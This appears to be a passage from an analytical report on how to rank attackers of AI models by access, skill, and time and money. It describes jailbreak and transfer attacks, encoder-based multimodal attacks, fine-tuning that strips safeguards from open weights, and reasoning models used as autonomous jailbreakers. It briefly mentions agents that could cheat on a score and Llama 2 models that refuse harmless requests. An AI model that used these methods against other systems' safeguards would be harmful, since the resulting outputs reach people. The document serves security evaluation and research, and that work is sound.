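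Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by knowledge as white-box, black-box or grey-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as the architecture without the parameters, or the parameters without the training data. Read strictly, this makes most people who attack an open-weight model grey-box attackers, because developers who publish weights often keep the training data private. Not having the training data hardly matters for a jailbreak, but it matters a great deal when the attacker is trying to find out whose records were in it.

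Separating control from knowledge is useful because an attacker can have one without the other. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights without seeing them, by uploading examples that the provider uses for training. Conversely, an employee might be able to copy the weights but not alter the deployed model. A single access scale has to rank one of these attackers above the other, and it's hard to see a reason for either order.

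### The steps between black-box and white-box

The term "grey-box" covers several intermediate kinds of access, most commonly access to output probabilities. *AISafetyLab* (2025), a toolkit that sorts 13 attack methods into three access classes, defines a grey-box attacker as one who can submit inputs and see the output text and its log probabilities.

Access to a model's output probabilities lets an attacker make steady progress while the model still appears to refuse everything. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting its answer by agreeing to help, and a change to the input raises this to 0.3%. An attacker who sees only text will get refusals almost every time in both cases, and would need thousands of replies to be confident that the change made any difference. An attacker who can read the probability of that opening immediately sees that it has tripled.

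Being able to change the settings that control how the model picks its words is another form of partial access. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 studies, calls attacks that exploit these settings grey-box. A fine-tuning service also gives partial access. The NIST taxonomy groups it with openly published weights, although a provider can inspect the examples uploaded to its service but not what people do with published weights on their own computers.

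The boundaries between levels are loose, so the same attack can be classified differently. AutoDAN improves a jailbreak with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and recombines them. *AISafetyLab* classifies it as grey-box, while Hong and colleagues list it as white-box only. The difference probably comes from how they treat probabilities. Hong and colleagues define log probabilities as a grey-box signal, but their experiments use only two groups of models, and they put methods that need a model's raw scores for possible next words in the white-box group.

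Access to the model does not give an attacker knowledge of its defences. In attack C, the attacker has the weights, but the hosted version may sit behind classifiers that the developer has never published. The attacker is then white-box towards the model and black-box towards the classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues deal with this by including adaptive attacks in their definition of white-box, which works for an attacker who knows everything. For the attacker in attack C, a tester would do better to state the access to each component ("the model's weights, but only queries to the classifiers") than to write "grey-box", which does not specify the access to each one.

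### Images, audio and synthetic data

The middle level of access is more clearly defined for image generators and models that read pictures. In these models, an encoder turns the text or picture into a list of numbers, and a generator produces the output from those numbers. Developers often build on an existing encoder such as CLIP, which anyone can download, so an attacker may have a copy of the encoder but not the generator. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks on such models by access, and every method it labels grey-box works through the encoder.

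These attacks look for a harmless-looking input x′ that the encoder places close to a forbidden input x. They maximise

cos(E(x′), E(x)),

where E is the encoder and the cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The search needs no contact with the generator. A filter that checks only the wording of the request may see nothing wrong with x′, while the generator receives almost the same numbers as it would have for x.

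A method's level may depend on its target. In the survey, MMA-Diffusion is grey-box when it attacks a generator that takes text, because it needs only the encoder. It is white-box when it attacks image editing, because it then uses the gradients of the system's safety checker.

Liu and colleagues also describe attacks that reconstruct part of the white-box information from queries. Without the weights, the attacker can estimate the gradient of a score L by trying a small change δ in both directions:

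gradient ≈ (L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) / 2δ.

Testing each number in the input separately takes two queries per number. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, so one step of the search would take about 301,000 queries. One published attack needs fewer queries because it changes only certain regions of the picture. It reads the model's output scores, which fits the survey's description of grey-box access, but the survey lists it as black-box. Under either label, the attack shows that queries can partly replace access, so an access level means little without a limit on the number of queries.

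The steps differ again for models that produce synthetic data, such as invented patient records that a hospital can share instead of real ones. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (Padariya, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025) reviews privacy attacks on two older kinds of model, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders. Here the attacker usually wants to learn about the people in the training data, such as whether it includes a particular patient's record.

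A full black-box attacker in this field sees only the synthetic records and can't query the model, so they have less access than an ordinary chatbot user. A partial black-box attacker also has some of the real training data, or the latent code, the compressed set of numbers from which the model produces a record. A white-box attacker knows something about the model's parameters, architecture, training algorithm or training data. Padariya and colleagues mention partial training data under both partial black-box and white-box access, which leaves the boundary between the two unclear.

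A GAN also has a component that a chatbot lacks. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real records from generated ones, and the generator learns to fool it. The survey describes a study in which an attacker copied a GAN using part of the real data in one scenario and access to the discriminator in another. A scale for attacks on GANs would therefore have to include access to the discriminator, a level that a scale for jailbreaks doesn't need.

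The terms for partial access therefore mean different things in different works:

| Work | Partial access means |
|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Some knowledge of the system, such as its architecture without its parameters |
| *AISafetyLab* | Queries, output text and log probabilities |
| Hong and colleagues | Limited signals such as log probabilities, or control over how the model picks words |
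| Liu and colleagues | In practice, access to the encoder |
| Padariya and colleagues | Part of the training data, or the latent code ("partial black-box") |
| WDTA | No such level |

"Grey-box" results for an image generator and a chatbot are not at the same level, even if each attacker had exactly what the relevant definition allows.

### Attacks developed on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker develops an attack on one model and then uses it on another. The attacker may have complete access to the first model and only a chat window for the second. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that many so-called black-box attacks are transfer attacks, in which a white-box algorithm generates the attack on an accessible model and the attacker then tries it on the target. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were leading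 models when tested, were developed this way on open-source models.

Such an attack is black-box if ranked by access to the target, but white-box if ranked by the highest access it uses anywhere. Hong and colleagues and WDTA both class it as black-box. That fits the definition of a level better, because anyone can download an open model. The computing power and expertise needed to prepare the attack count as effort and skill.

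Ranking an attack only by the access it needs to its target is less convincing when the attack is prepared on another model that is not public. Suppose a former employee has kept the weights of last year's version of a closed model and uses them to prepare an attack on this year's. The former employee can reach the target only through a chat window, but hardly anyone else could prepare the attack the same way, so the ranking should count access to the old version as a separate requirement.

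Some cases also fall between having a similar model and having the same one. A company may fine-tune an open-weight model for customer service and keep the result private. An attacker who identifies the original can download something very close to the target. This is formally a black-box attack, although the attacker may know almost all of the model's weights. How much the hidden fine-tuning protects the company depends on how far it changed the model, which the "black-box" label doesn't measure.

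White-box methods are not better in every case. The same 2024 paper notes that some black-box methods are competitive on language models and produce natural-sounding text, while the leading white-box methods tend to produce strings that look like gibberish. An attacker can also combine the two by using the output of one as the starting point for the other. Still, transfer weakens a common assumption behind access levels, that a developer who keeps the weights secret only has to worry about attacks devised through the public interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, away from the provider's monitoring.

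### What open weights do to the ranking

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone has the highest level of access, L4. A ranking by access still distinguishes methods that use the weights from those that don't, but it no longer separates attackers, because an amateur and a state laboratory have the same access.

In the previous section, C had an access score of 3 because its method uses the weights, so B (1, 3, 2) and C (3, 1, 2) could not be ranked against each other. But anyone can download those weights. If the score measures only the access an attacker has to gain beyond what the public already has, C's access score falls to 1 and its capability becomes (1, 1, 2). The three attacks can then be ranked from lowest to highest as A (1, 1, 1), C and B, and access doesn't affect the order because all three have an access score of 1.

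Both ways of scoring access are useful. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know which attacks depend on the weights, since publication will make those attacks possible for many more people. Once the weights are public, the second way is more informative, because people who all have the same file still differ in skill and motivation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

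Open weights also change what counts as an attack. Hong and colleagues argue that malicious fine-tuning and parameter editing are "distinct deployment threats", not simply stronger versions of prompting through a public interface. Their experiments give some support to treating prompting separately. The same black-box attacks turned previously safe answers into harmful ones at about the same rate on six hosted models (20.4%) and on five models that they ran themselves with full access (21.2%). The models differed in much else besides access, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the weights, but it gives no sign that hidden weights made a model harder to attack with a prompt. Hiding the weights does prevent attackers from changing the model or running it without the developer's other safeguards.

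Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on those other safeguards, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks them to consider the whole range of altered versions that other people may produce. Its list of alterations includes:

- fine-tuning on new examples;
- steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs;
- editing or pruning, which changes or removes selected parts;
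- quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware;
- distillation, which trains another model on the first one's outputs;
- merging the model with others.

Some of these are everyday engineering. Someone who compresses a model to fit on a laptop may weaken its safeguards without meaning to, and it would be odd to assign that person a level of attacker capability.

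### Whether safeguards survive modification

Researchers have tried to make the safeguards in a model's weights hard to remove, a property they call tamper resistance. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, describes two approaches as promising but early-stage and technically demanding. The first is training designed with tampering in mind, and the second is unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of possible modifications.

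Published claims are often more optimistic than that, partly because researchers test their own defences. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. *TamperBench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps when outside testers attack them. The paper introduces a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. It measures how useful each model remains as well as how harmful it becomes, because a model that never refuses but can't answer questions is of little use to an attacker.

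The number of steps may be a poor measure. O'Brien and colleagues reported strong resistance in models whose developers kept dangerous material out of the training data, leaving little for an attacker to recover. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues instead that the resistance is an artefact of the parameterization, the particular way in which the numbers represent the model, and that changing the parameterization gives an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance with little effort.

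A toy example shows how that could happen. Suppose a model has a single output, f. In version 1, training adjusts f directly. In version 2, f = 0.01 × v and training adjusts v. The two versions can give identical answers. In the simplest kind of training, however, a step that moves f by 1 in version 1 moves it by only 0.01², or 0.0001, in version 2. Version 2 therefore appears 10,000 times more resistant, but an attacker can remove the difference by multiplying the step size by 10,000. A real model is far more complicated, and a dispute over one set of results does not prove that filtering the training data is useless. Still, withstanding many training steps at settings the defender chose is weak evidence of resistance.

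Even real resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps may not be much of an obstacle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that an attack of that length may take only minutes and tens of dollars. It also finds that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models do not mention tampering tests. The only exception it identifies for adversarial fine-tuning before release is OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025). More testing would help, but it cannot cover every attack, because even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in step size, length and training algorithm, and each combination takes computing time to test.

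## Levels defined by skill

When everyone can download a model's weights, attackers differ mainly in what they know how to do. Ranking attacks by skill is harder than ranking them by access, because a tester can check whether an attack used the weights but can't tell from the prompt alone how much expertise went into writing it.

### Fifty attacks at three levels

Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Educational LLMs*, sorted fifty attacks on language models by how sophisticated the attacker has to be, to find out which ones schools and universities should worry about most. For their systematic literature review, they searched three databases for papers published from 2020 to 2024 and kept 60 of the 1,542 results after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. A manual search of incident databases, security guidance and white papers added ten more sources. Their tables list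 39 attacks on models and 11 on the infrastructure around them, such as servers and cloud accounts.

The level of an attack is:

- low, if the attacker uses a single step such as a simple, direct prompt, or needs little expertise, or needs no internal knowledge of the model or its infrastructure;
- medium, if the attacker takes several steps in sequence but uses no very specialised techniques or tools;
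- high, if the attacker has to use specialised or advanced tactics, skills, methods or tools, or needs in-depth knowledge of the model or its infrastructure.

Three attacks involving images show how the levels are meant to differ. At the low level, the attacker combines an image with malicious text so that the model generates a misleading picture, which takes basic prompt-writing and some trial and error. At the medium level, the attacker uses a cross-modal attack, exploiting a weakness in how the model handles one kind of input, such as audio, to trigger the response they want. This takes several steps and some knowledge of how the model links different kinds of input. At the high level, the attacker changes an image's pixels so slightly that people don't notice but the model misreads it. Zahid and colleagues rate this attack as high because it requires expertise and in-depth knowledge of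 the model.

Their tables put 13 attacks at low, 15 at medium and 22 at high. (For three of the fifty, the text and the tables give different levels. The counts here follow the tables.)

Because the definitions join their criteria with "or", the same attack can fit two levels. For example, a single prompt that a specialist spent a month devising is low because sending it takes one step, but also high because devising it took advanced skill. The definitions include no rule for choosing between the two levels.

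A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training, and the model misbehaves when the trigger appears in its input. In one version of the attack, the attacker trains a whole model with a backdoor in it and offers the model to the public. Zahid and colleagues rate the skill required as low because the attacker controls the training and needs no inside knowledge of anyone else's model. But training a language model that strangers will want to use takes a lot of skill by most people's standards, and a good deal of money.

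The same problem arises with the three example attacks. Attack A, the pasted role-play prompt, is low by the definitions, because the attacker writes nothing and pasting is a single step that takes no expertise. But Zahid and colleagues list the best-known role-play jailbreak as medium, because writing one takes creativity and an understanding of role-play. Attack B, the long conversation, matches their "multi-step jailbreak", which is medium. If the conversation only works for someone with long practice, though, it requires specialised skill and B is high. Attack C, the published optimisation program, is high even if the person running it has no idea how it works, because the definition counts specialised tools as well as specialised skills. In the earlier illustrative scores, B needed far more skill than C.

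### The same attacks rated for risk

Zahid and colleagues also rated all fifty attacks for the risk they pose to education. They used DREAD, which scores each threat from 0 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and averages the results. The scores are the team's subjective judgements, and they expect other experts to score the attacks differently. The team rated four attacks as critical risks, 32 as high and 14 as medium.

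| Sophistication | Critical risk | High risk | Medium risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Medium | 1 | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| High | 0 | 9 | 13 | 22 |

Three of the four attacks rated as critical risks need little sophistication: two kinds of prompt injection and a way of disguising forbidden words. The fourth is the multi-step jailbreak. Highly sophisticated attacks make up 13 of the 14 in the lowest risk group, and none is a critical risk.

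It would be easy to conclude that unskilled attacks are the most dangerous. Much of the pattern is built into the arithmetic, however, because three of the five scores measure ease. Reproducibility and exploitability measure how easily an attacker can repeat and launch the attack, and discoverability measures how easily they can find the weakness. An attack that takes one step gets 10 for reproducibility by definition. If we leave out those three scores, the pattern reverses:

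| Sophistication | Average damage | Average for affected users |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Medium | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| High | 7.5 | 8.2 |

The image attacks show the same reversal. The invisible pixel changes score 7.5 for damage but have a combined risk score of 6.5, while the misleading picture scores 5 for damage and has a combined risk score of 8.5. A university deciding what to fix first may reasonably want the combined score, since more people can carry out an easy attack. But that score isn't independent evidence that simple attacks do more harm.

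Exploitability is supposed to reflect the skills and experience an attacker needs, so it should nearly match the sophistication level, but for some attacks the two conflict. Planting a backdoor in a model that other people will fine-tune is rated high in sophistication, yet it scores 10 for exploitability, which means it needs only available tools or no skill at all. The "square attack", a random search that changes parts of the input, is rated low in sophistication but scores 5, which means it needs specialised tactics. The same team rated these attacks on both scales and ranked them in opposite orders, so the levels probably need tighter definitions.

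### Grading the prompt instead of the attacker

Another approach is to grade the prompt, which a tester can at least read. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Strata-Sword*, did this at the Chinese company Alibaba. They sorted 15 jailbreak methods by "reasoning complexity", meaning how much work the model has to do to see what the request is really asking for. They consider three factors:

- logical depth, the number of reasoning steps needed to reach the real intention;
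- linguistic ambiguity, how far the wording hides it;
- task overhead, how much other work, such as reading code, the model has to do on the way.

Level 1 is a plain harmful request. A method belongs to level 2 if it has a simple form of any one factor, for example one or two reasoning steps. It belongs to level 3 if it has a complex form of any factor, such as more than three steps, or simple forms of two different factors. These rules place one method at level 1, six at level 2 and eight at level 3. Three of the level 3 methods are new and rely on features of written Chinese.

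Zhao and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from an existing collection, translated them into Chinese, and built the level 2 and level 3 versions from them. They tested 23 models and had another model judge whether each answer was unsafe. The average success rates were:

| Models | English, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Chinese, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 open models | 24% | 31% | 64% | 28% | 41% | 70% |
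| 12 open reasoning models | 5% | 11% | 48% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| 5 closed models | 0.2% | 6% | 30% | 0.8% | 12% | 29% |

(Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer.)

The average success rate rises with every level, but the rates for individual models don't always. On Vicuna-7B, an early open model, plain requests in Chinese succeeded 73% of the time and level 2 requests only 51%, perhaps because a weak model fails to understand a disguised request and so gives no harmful answer. The levels also overlap. Averaged over all the models, the most successful level 2 methods beat the least successful level 3 method, which was the multi-turn one. Zhao and colleagues attribute its weak result to their having sent all the turns together as a single message. Nobody read the replies and adapted, so the result is weak evidence about attack B.

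The benchmark shows developers which kinds of disguise their models fail to detect, but it doesn't measure the attacker's skill, because a prompt that is complex for the model to read may be easy to produce or send. Several of the methods are mechanical rewrites that a short program can apply to a thousand requests as easily as to one. Combining two level 2 methods produces a level 3 prompt with hardly any extra skill. Anyone who has a finished level 3 prompt can send it with no more effort than a level 1 prompt. Conversely, an expert may spend weeks finding a short phrase that works and is simple to read.

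| Attack | Zahid and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A: pasted role-play prompt | Low for the person who pastes it, medium for the person who wrote it | Level 2 |
| B: long conversation | Medium, or high if it takes long practice | Level 3 |
| C: optimisation program | High | Not covered; level 1 if the request itself stays in plain words |

Programs like the one in attack C often leave the harmful request unchanged and add a computed string of characters that doesn't disguise it. An attack that uses the model's weights can therefore look like the simplest of the three if attacks are judged by how hard they are to read.

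### Discovering an attack and reusing it

Most of these difficulties come from treating two kinds of skill as one. Discovery skill is the expertise someone needs to find an attack that works. Reuse skill is the expertise someone needs to carry it out once they have everything that is publicly available. Write d for the first and r(t) for the second, where t is the date. Then

r(t) ≤ d,

because the discoverer can always repeat the attack. As long as the target doesn't change, r(t) can only fall. Publishing a prompt or packaging a method as a program lowers r(t) but leaves d as it was, since the original discovery still took whatever it took.

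For attacks A and C, the discovery skill d might be 3, but publication has lowered the reuse skill r(t) to 1. Publishing a successful transcript of attack B helps other people less, because the model may answer them differently and they then have to know what to say next. The reuse skill for B therefore stays close to the discovery skill until someone automates the conversation.

Zahid and colleagues describe a similar drop in required skill for ransomware, software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. They rate a ransomware attack on a university's AI systems as high in sophistication and give it a risk score of 7. But criminals can also rent ransomware as a service, which requires much less skill. They state that raising the reproducibility score to 10 for this reason would bring the overall risk to 9.5. Their formula gives (10 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 5) / 5 = 8, which is still high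 rather than critical. To reach 9.5, the scores for exploitability and discoverability would also have to rise. They may have meant this, since a rented service also makes the attack easier to launch.

The skill needed to reuse an attack can rise again when the target changes. Among the level 2 methods in *Strata-Sword*, a role-play template did unusually well, and Zhao and colleagues think this was because it did not appear in the common public collections of jailbreaks. Publishing a prompt makes it easier to use but also less likely to work, because developers can train their models on those collections. After a fix, an expert may need to repair the old prompt, or it may be beyond repair.

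A skill level should come with a date and the version of the target so that another person can check and correct it. For example, the incomplete rating "Attack A, skill 1" could become "Attack A, reuse skill 1 and discovery skill 3, on the March version of the model, as of 1 June."

The relevant skill depends on the decision being made. A developer who wants to know how many people could misuse a model now should look at reuse skill. A developer about to release a new safeguard should look at discovery skill, because nobody has found an attack on it yet. One skilled person may be enough to find one, and others can then reuse the prompt. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, by Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), notes that some strategies discovered by people, including multi-turn attacks, do not emerge naturally from automated methods but work well across models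 once someone has found them.

Publishing attacks also seems to lower the skill needed to discover the next one. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents tried to invent better programs of the kind used in attack C. The agents were given more than 30 published methods with their results. They then repeatedly proposed a new method, wrote the code, and tested it with a fixed amount of computing. This loop ran on its own, though the researchers could step in if an agent got stuck or found a way to cheat on the score.

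The targets were two models built to resist attacks. The first was an open model from OpenAI that checks whether messages are safe. The best published method got past it for 48% of 40 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the agents' best method for 80%. The second was a Meta model specially trained to resist prompt injection. The best existing automated method succeeded against it 82% of the time, and the agents' best method 100%.

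The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. *Claudini* also reports runs in which the agents started with one published method instead of the library, although they still had internet access. The score measures how far the target is from producing the attacker's chosen text, so lower is better. The best score for an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.12 with the library and 2.12 without it. For an agent using GPT-5.5, the best scores were 1.06 and 6.03, respectively. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning published methods, and new ideas were rare.

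So publishing an attack leaves its own d unchanged but makes later attacks easier to find, at least when they resemble old ones. The researchers also released their new attacks, which lowers the skill needed to reuse them and gives the next agent a larger library. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses the same kind of loop for written jailbreaks. A coding agent edits a program that generates the prompts, tries it on target models, and keeps each change only if the score improves.

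### Models that attack other models

In those experiments, AI agents wrote attack programs. A model can also take the attacker's place in the conversation, which might make attack B available to beginners. Panfilov and colleagues ran the largest comparison, testing more than 600 pairings of 22 attacking models with 29 targets. Since a model with safety training usually refuses to attack another model, they first "unlocked" the attackers by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples.

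Each attacker used four published methods in which one model writes messages for another. Three refine a single message, and the fourth is Crescendo, the gradual conversation described earlier. The goals were 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. An attack had up to 25 tries and counted as successful if any of them worked. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the best method.

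They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. More capable models were better attackers, and their success rose almost linearly with their exam scores. More capable models were also harder targets, and success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in social-science subjects such as psychology than with those in science and engineering. This suggests that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, but a correlation doesn't prove it, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of persuasion.

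The second trend depends on the capability gap, which Panfilov and colleagues define as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. For the median target, they estimate

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. For an attacker with a score of 62%, the formula predicts a success rate of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against a target that also scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%.

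If the formula is right, the skill an attack requires depends on the target's capability, so a fixed skill level becomes outdated whenever a developer releases a better model. A more capable target raises the skill an attacker needs, but a more capable open model, which anyone can unlock and use as an attacker, lowers the skill a person needs against every system already in use. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest deployed systems after any release of a much stronger open model.

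A target model's resistance depends on more than its capability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would predict. Three were from the Llama 2 series, which is known for refusing too many requests, including harmless ones. The fourth, a small Llama 3 model, seems to have had training against attacks of this kind. Later Llama models fit the general trend again. Developers can evidently add resistance through safety training, though this sometimes makes the model less useful.

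Panfilov and colleagues also apply the formula to a human attacker. They assume this person would score 89.8% on the exam and predict that their success will decline as models improve. This is plausible for someone who never learns anything new, but people do learn, and a new attack method shifts the whole curve, as the study's comparison of four methods shows. The forecast also doesn't cover a person who has a strong model to help.

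### Reasoning models as jailbreakers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, looked at whether a model needs special preparation to attack another one. They took four reasoning models as they were, without unlocking them, and gave each a system prompt with a harmful goal, advice on handling refusals, and suggestions for persuading the target. The attacker then talked to the target for ten turns with no further human help. With 70 harmful goals and nine target models, this came to 25,200 messages. Three models scored every answer from 0 to 5 for harm, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. (Two of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker as well.)

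The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one answer got the top score. Each goal had 36 conversations (four attackers times nine targets) in which this could happen, so the rate is much higher than the chance that one attacker will succeed against one target. In cybercrime, the category with the most top scores, about 8% of individual answers got the top score.

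The results for particular models varied widely:

| Attacker | Goals with a top score on any target | Target | Goals with a top score from any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

The table shows four of the nine targets. The gap between 90% and 3% is probably more useful to a developer than the headline result, because it shows that the same attackers can be a serious problem for one model and a minor one for another.

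Two control experiments support the claim that the conversations produced the harmful answers. When the researchers put the harmful requests directly to the targets, even the most compliant target gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4% of them. When the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, only 4 of 900 answers got the top score. Reasoning ability helps an attacker but is not enough. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, was a poor attacker. It often announced its tactics to the target, and sometimes it lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

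Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. The evidence about non-experts is weaker than it looks, because none took part in the study. The researchers found that a short instruction to jailbreak the target did not seem to work, and that the attacking models needed a detailed system prompt, which the researchers had improved through extensive testing. The models mostly used the persuasion strategies listed in that prompt and added little of their own, so a fair amount of the skill came from the experts who wrote it.

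The distinction between discovering an attack and reusing it applies here too. A beginner who had the prompt could start the attack and leave it to run, but one who didn't would have to write a prompt that works. Hagendorff and colleagues share theirs only with researchers on request, which for now keeps the skill needed to reuse the attack above the minimum. That skill will drop to the minimum if someone posts a similar prompt.

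The researchers also tried a simple defence in which every message to the target included a fixed reminder to refuse harmful requests. In a smaller test with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 messages led to a top score. They did not adjust the attacker's instructions for the reminder or measure whether the reminder made the target less helpful.

### Whether borrowed skill counts

Suppose a beginner uses a reasoning model to carry out attack B. Does the attack still require a skill score of 3?

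The case for counting the model's skill as the attacker's own is that the target gives the same harmful answer whether a person or a program chose the words. Rankings already treat other help this way. Attack C has a low skill score because somebody else wrote the program, and the attacker doesn't have to understand it. If a beginner with a free chatbot can carry out attack B, then a beginner's skill is enough, and a developer who tests only against unaided beginners will overestimate the target's safety.

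The case against is that a model, unlike a program, may not do what its user wants. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped once it had broken the target, citing ethical limits. Panfilov and colleagues had to retrain their attacker models before running the study. *AutoAdv* (2025), another system in which one model attacks another over several turns, uses Grok 3 Mini as its attacker because it was more compliant and had weaker safety training than the alternatives. A beginner who relies on a model's skill therefore needs a model that will comply. The model's developer can notice the misuse and close the account, or train the next version to refuse, but an expert's own skill can't be withdrawn in these ways.

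A beginner who gets a harmful answer with help may also be unable to tell whether it is any good. Hagendorff and colleagues could not confirm that all the harmful answers they collected were accurate. A beginner following a set of instructions would probably carry out a wrong step that an expert would spot.

The second case describes the conditions correctly, but they are reasons to record the borrowed model rather than ignore it. As with public weights, if anyone can use the attacking model and its instructions are public, both belong to the baseline that every attacker has, and the skill score should count only what the person must add. If the model or the instructions are private, the ranking should list access to them as a separate requirement.

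Attack B therefore has two skill scores. An unaided person still needs a 3. A person with today's public models needs less, but perhaps still a 2, because they have to find a model that won't refuse and write instructions that work. If someone publishes those instructions, the second score falls to 1. With public weights, B and C would then both require the capability (1, 1, 2), and the long conversation would no longer rank above the optimisation program.

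## Levels defined by time, money and people

An attacker who relies on a model's skill instead of their own still has to pay for the computing and wait for the result. Experts also have limited time, money and staff, and several organisations rank or measure attacks by those limits.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

Evaluators who follow the methodology of the Common Criteria (2022), an IT security standard, score each attack on five factors and add up the points to get its "attack potential". Two international standards bodies also publish the methodology under the name ISO/IEC 18045, and Common Criteria's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) confirms that the versions have the same content.

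| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is impossible |
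| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge means information about the specific product, from what anyone can read online to secrets that only a few employees know. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access, how many copies of the product they use up, and the risk that someone notices.

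A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and anything above that Beyond High. A product resists attackers of a given potential only if every attack that works against it requires a higher potential. If its maker claims that it resists attackers with High potential, one successful attack worth 21 points is enough for it to fail.

The three example attacks might score as follows, if nobody monitors the attackers' accounts:

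| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pasted role-play prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: long conversation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C: optimisation program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

B needs an expert, and C needs rented hardware, which seems to fit the definition of specialised equipment. An evaluator who considered the hardware standard would give C no points. If the developer had kept the weights secret, they would probably count as critical knowledge, and C would score 15 points and be rated Moderate.

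As they stand, all three attacks are Basic. A product vulnerable to any of them would fail even the lowest of the standard's five grades of vulnerability analysis. That seems fair for the product, but it doesn't help a developer tell the attacks apart. According to the methodology, its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology. Rating attacks on chatbots would require much finer steps at the bottom of the scale.

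### Trading time for expertise

Because the points are added, more time can make up for less expertise. An attack scores 7 if it takes an expert up to a week (6 + 1), a proficient person up to a month (3 + 4), or a layman up to two months (0 + 7). Less than two extra months therefore offsets the difference between a layman and an expert.

The methodology explicitly allows its factors to replace one another to some degree. Where an attacker has a choice, the evaluator scores the less demanding combination. This gives a single answer even when a goal has several minimal requirements, but only for someone who accepts how the table weighs the factors against one another.

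Some attacks take time but little skill. In the methodology's example, a system protects accounts with a four- to six-digit number that has no repeated digits or simple sequences. There are 5,026 possible four-digit numbers, so an attacker needs about 2,513 guesses on average. Each terminal allows five guesses every five minutes, so the average attack takes about 42 hours. A layman can do this within days, and the attack scores 1 point in total. (In the example, this is too low to rate, although the table of bands starts Basic at 0.) The plain requests that Chouldechova and colleagues repeated fifty times similarly required only patience.

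With Attack B, by contrast, a layman who spends two months on it may never learn to steer the conversation, or may become skilled enough that they no longer count as a layman.

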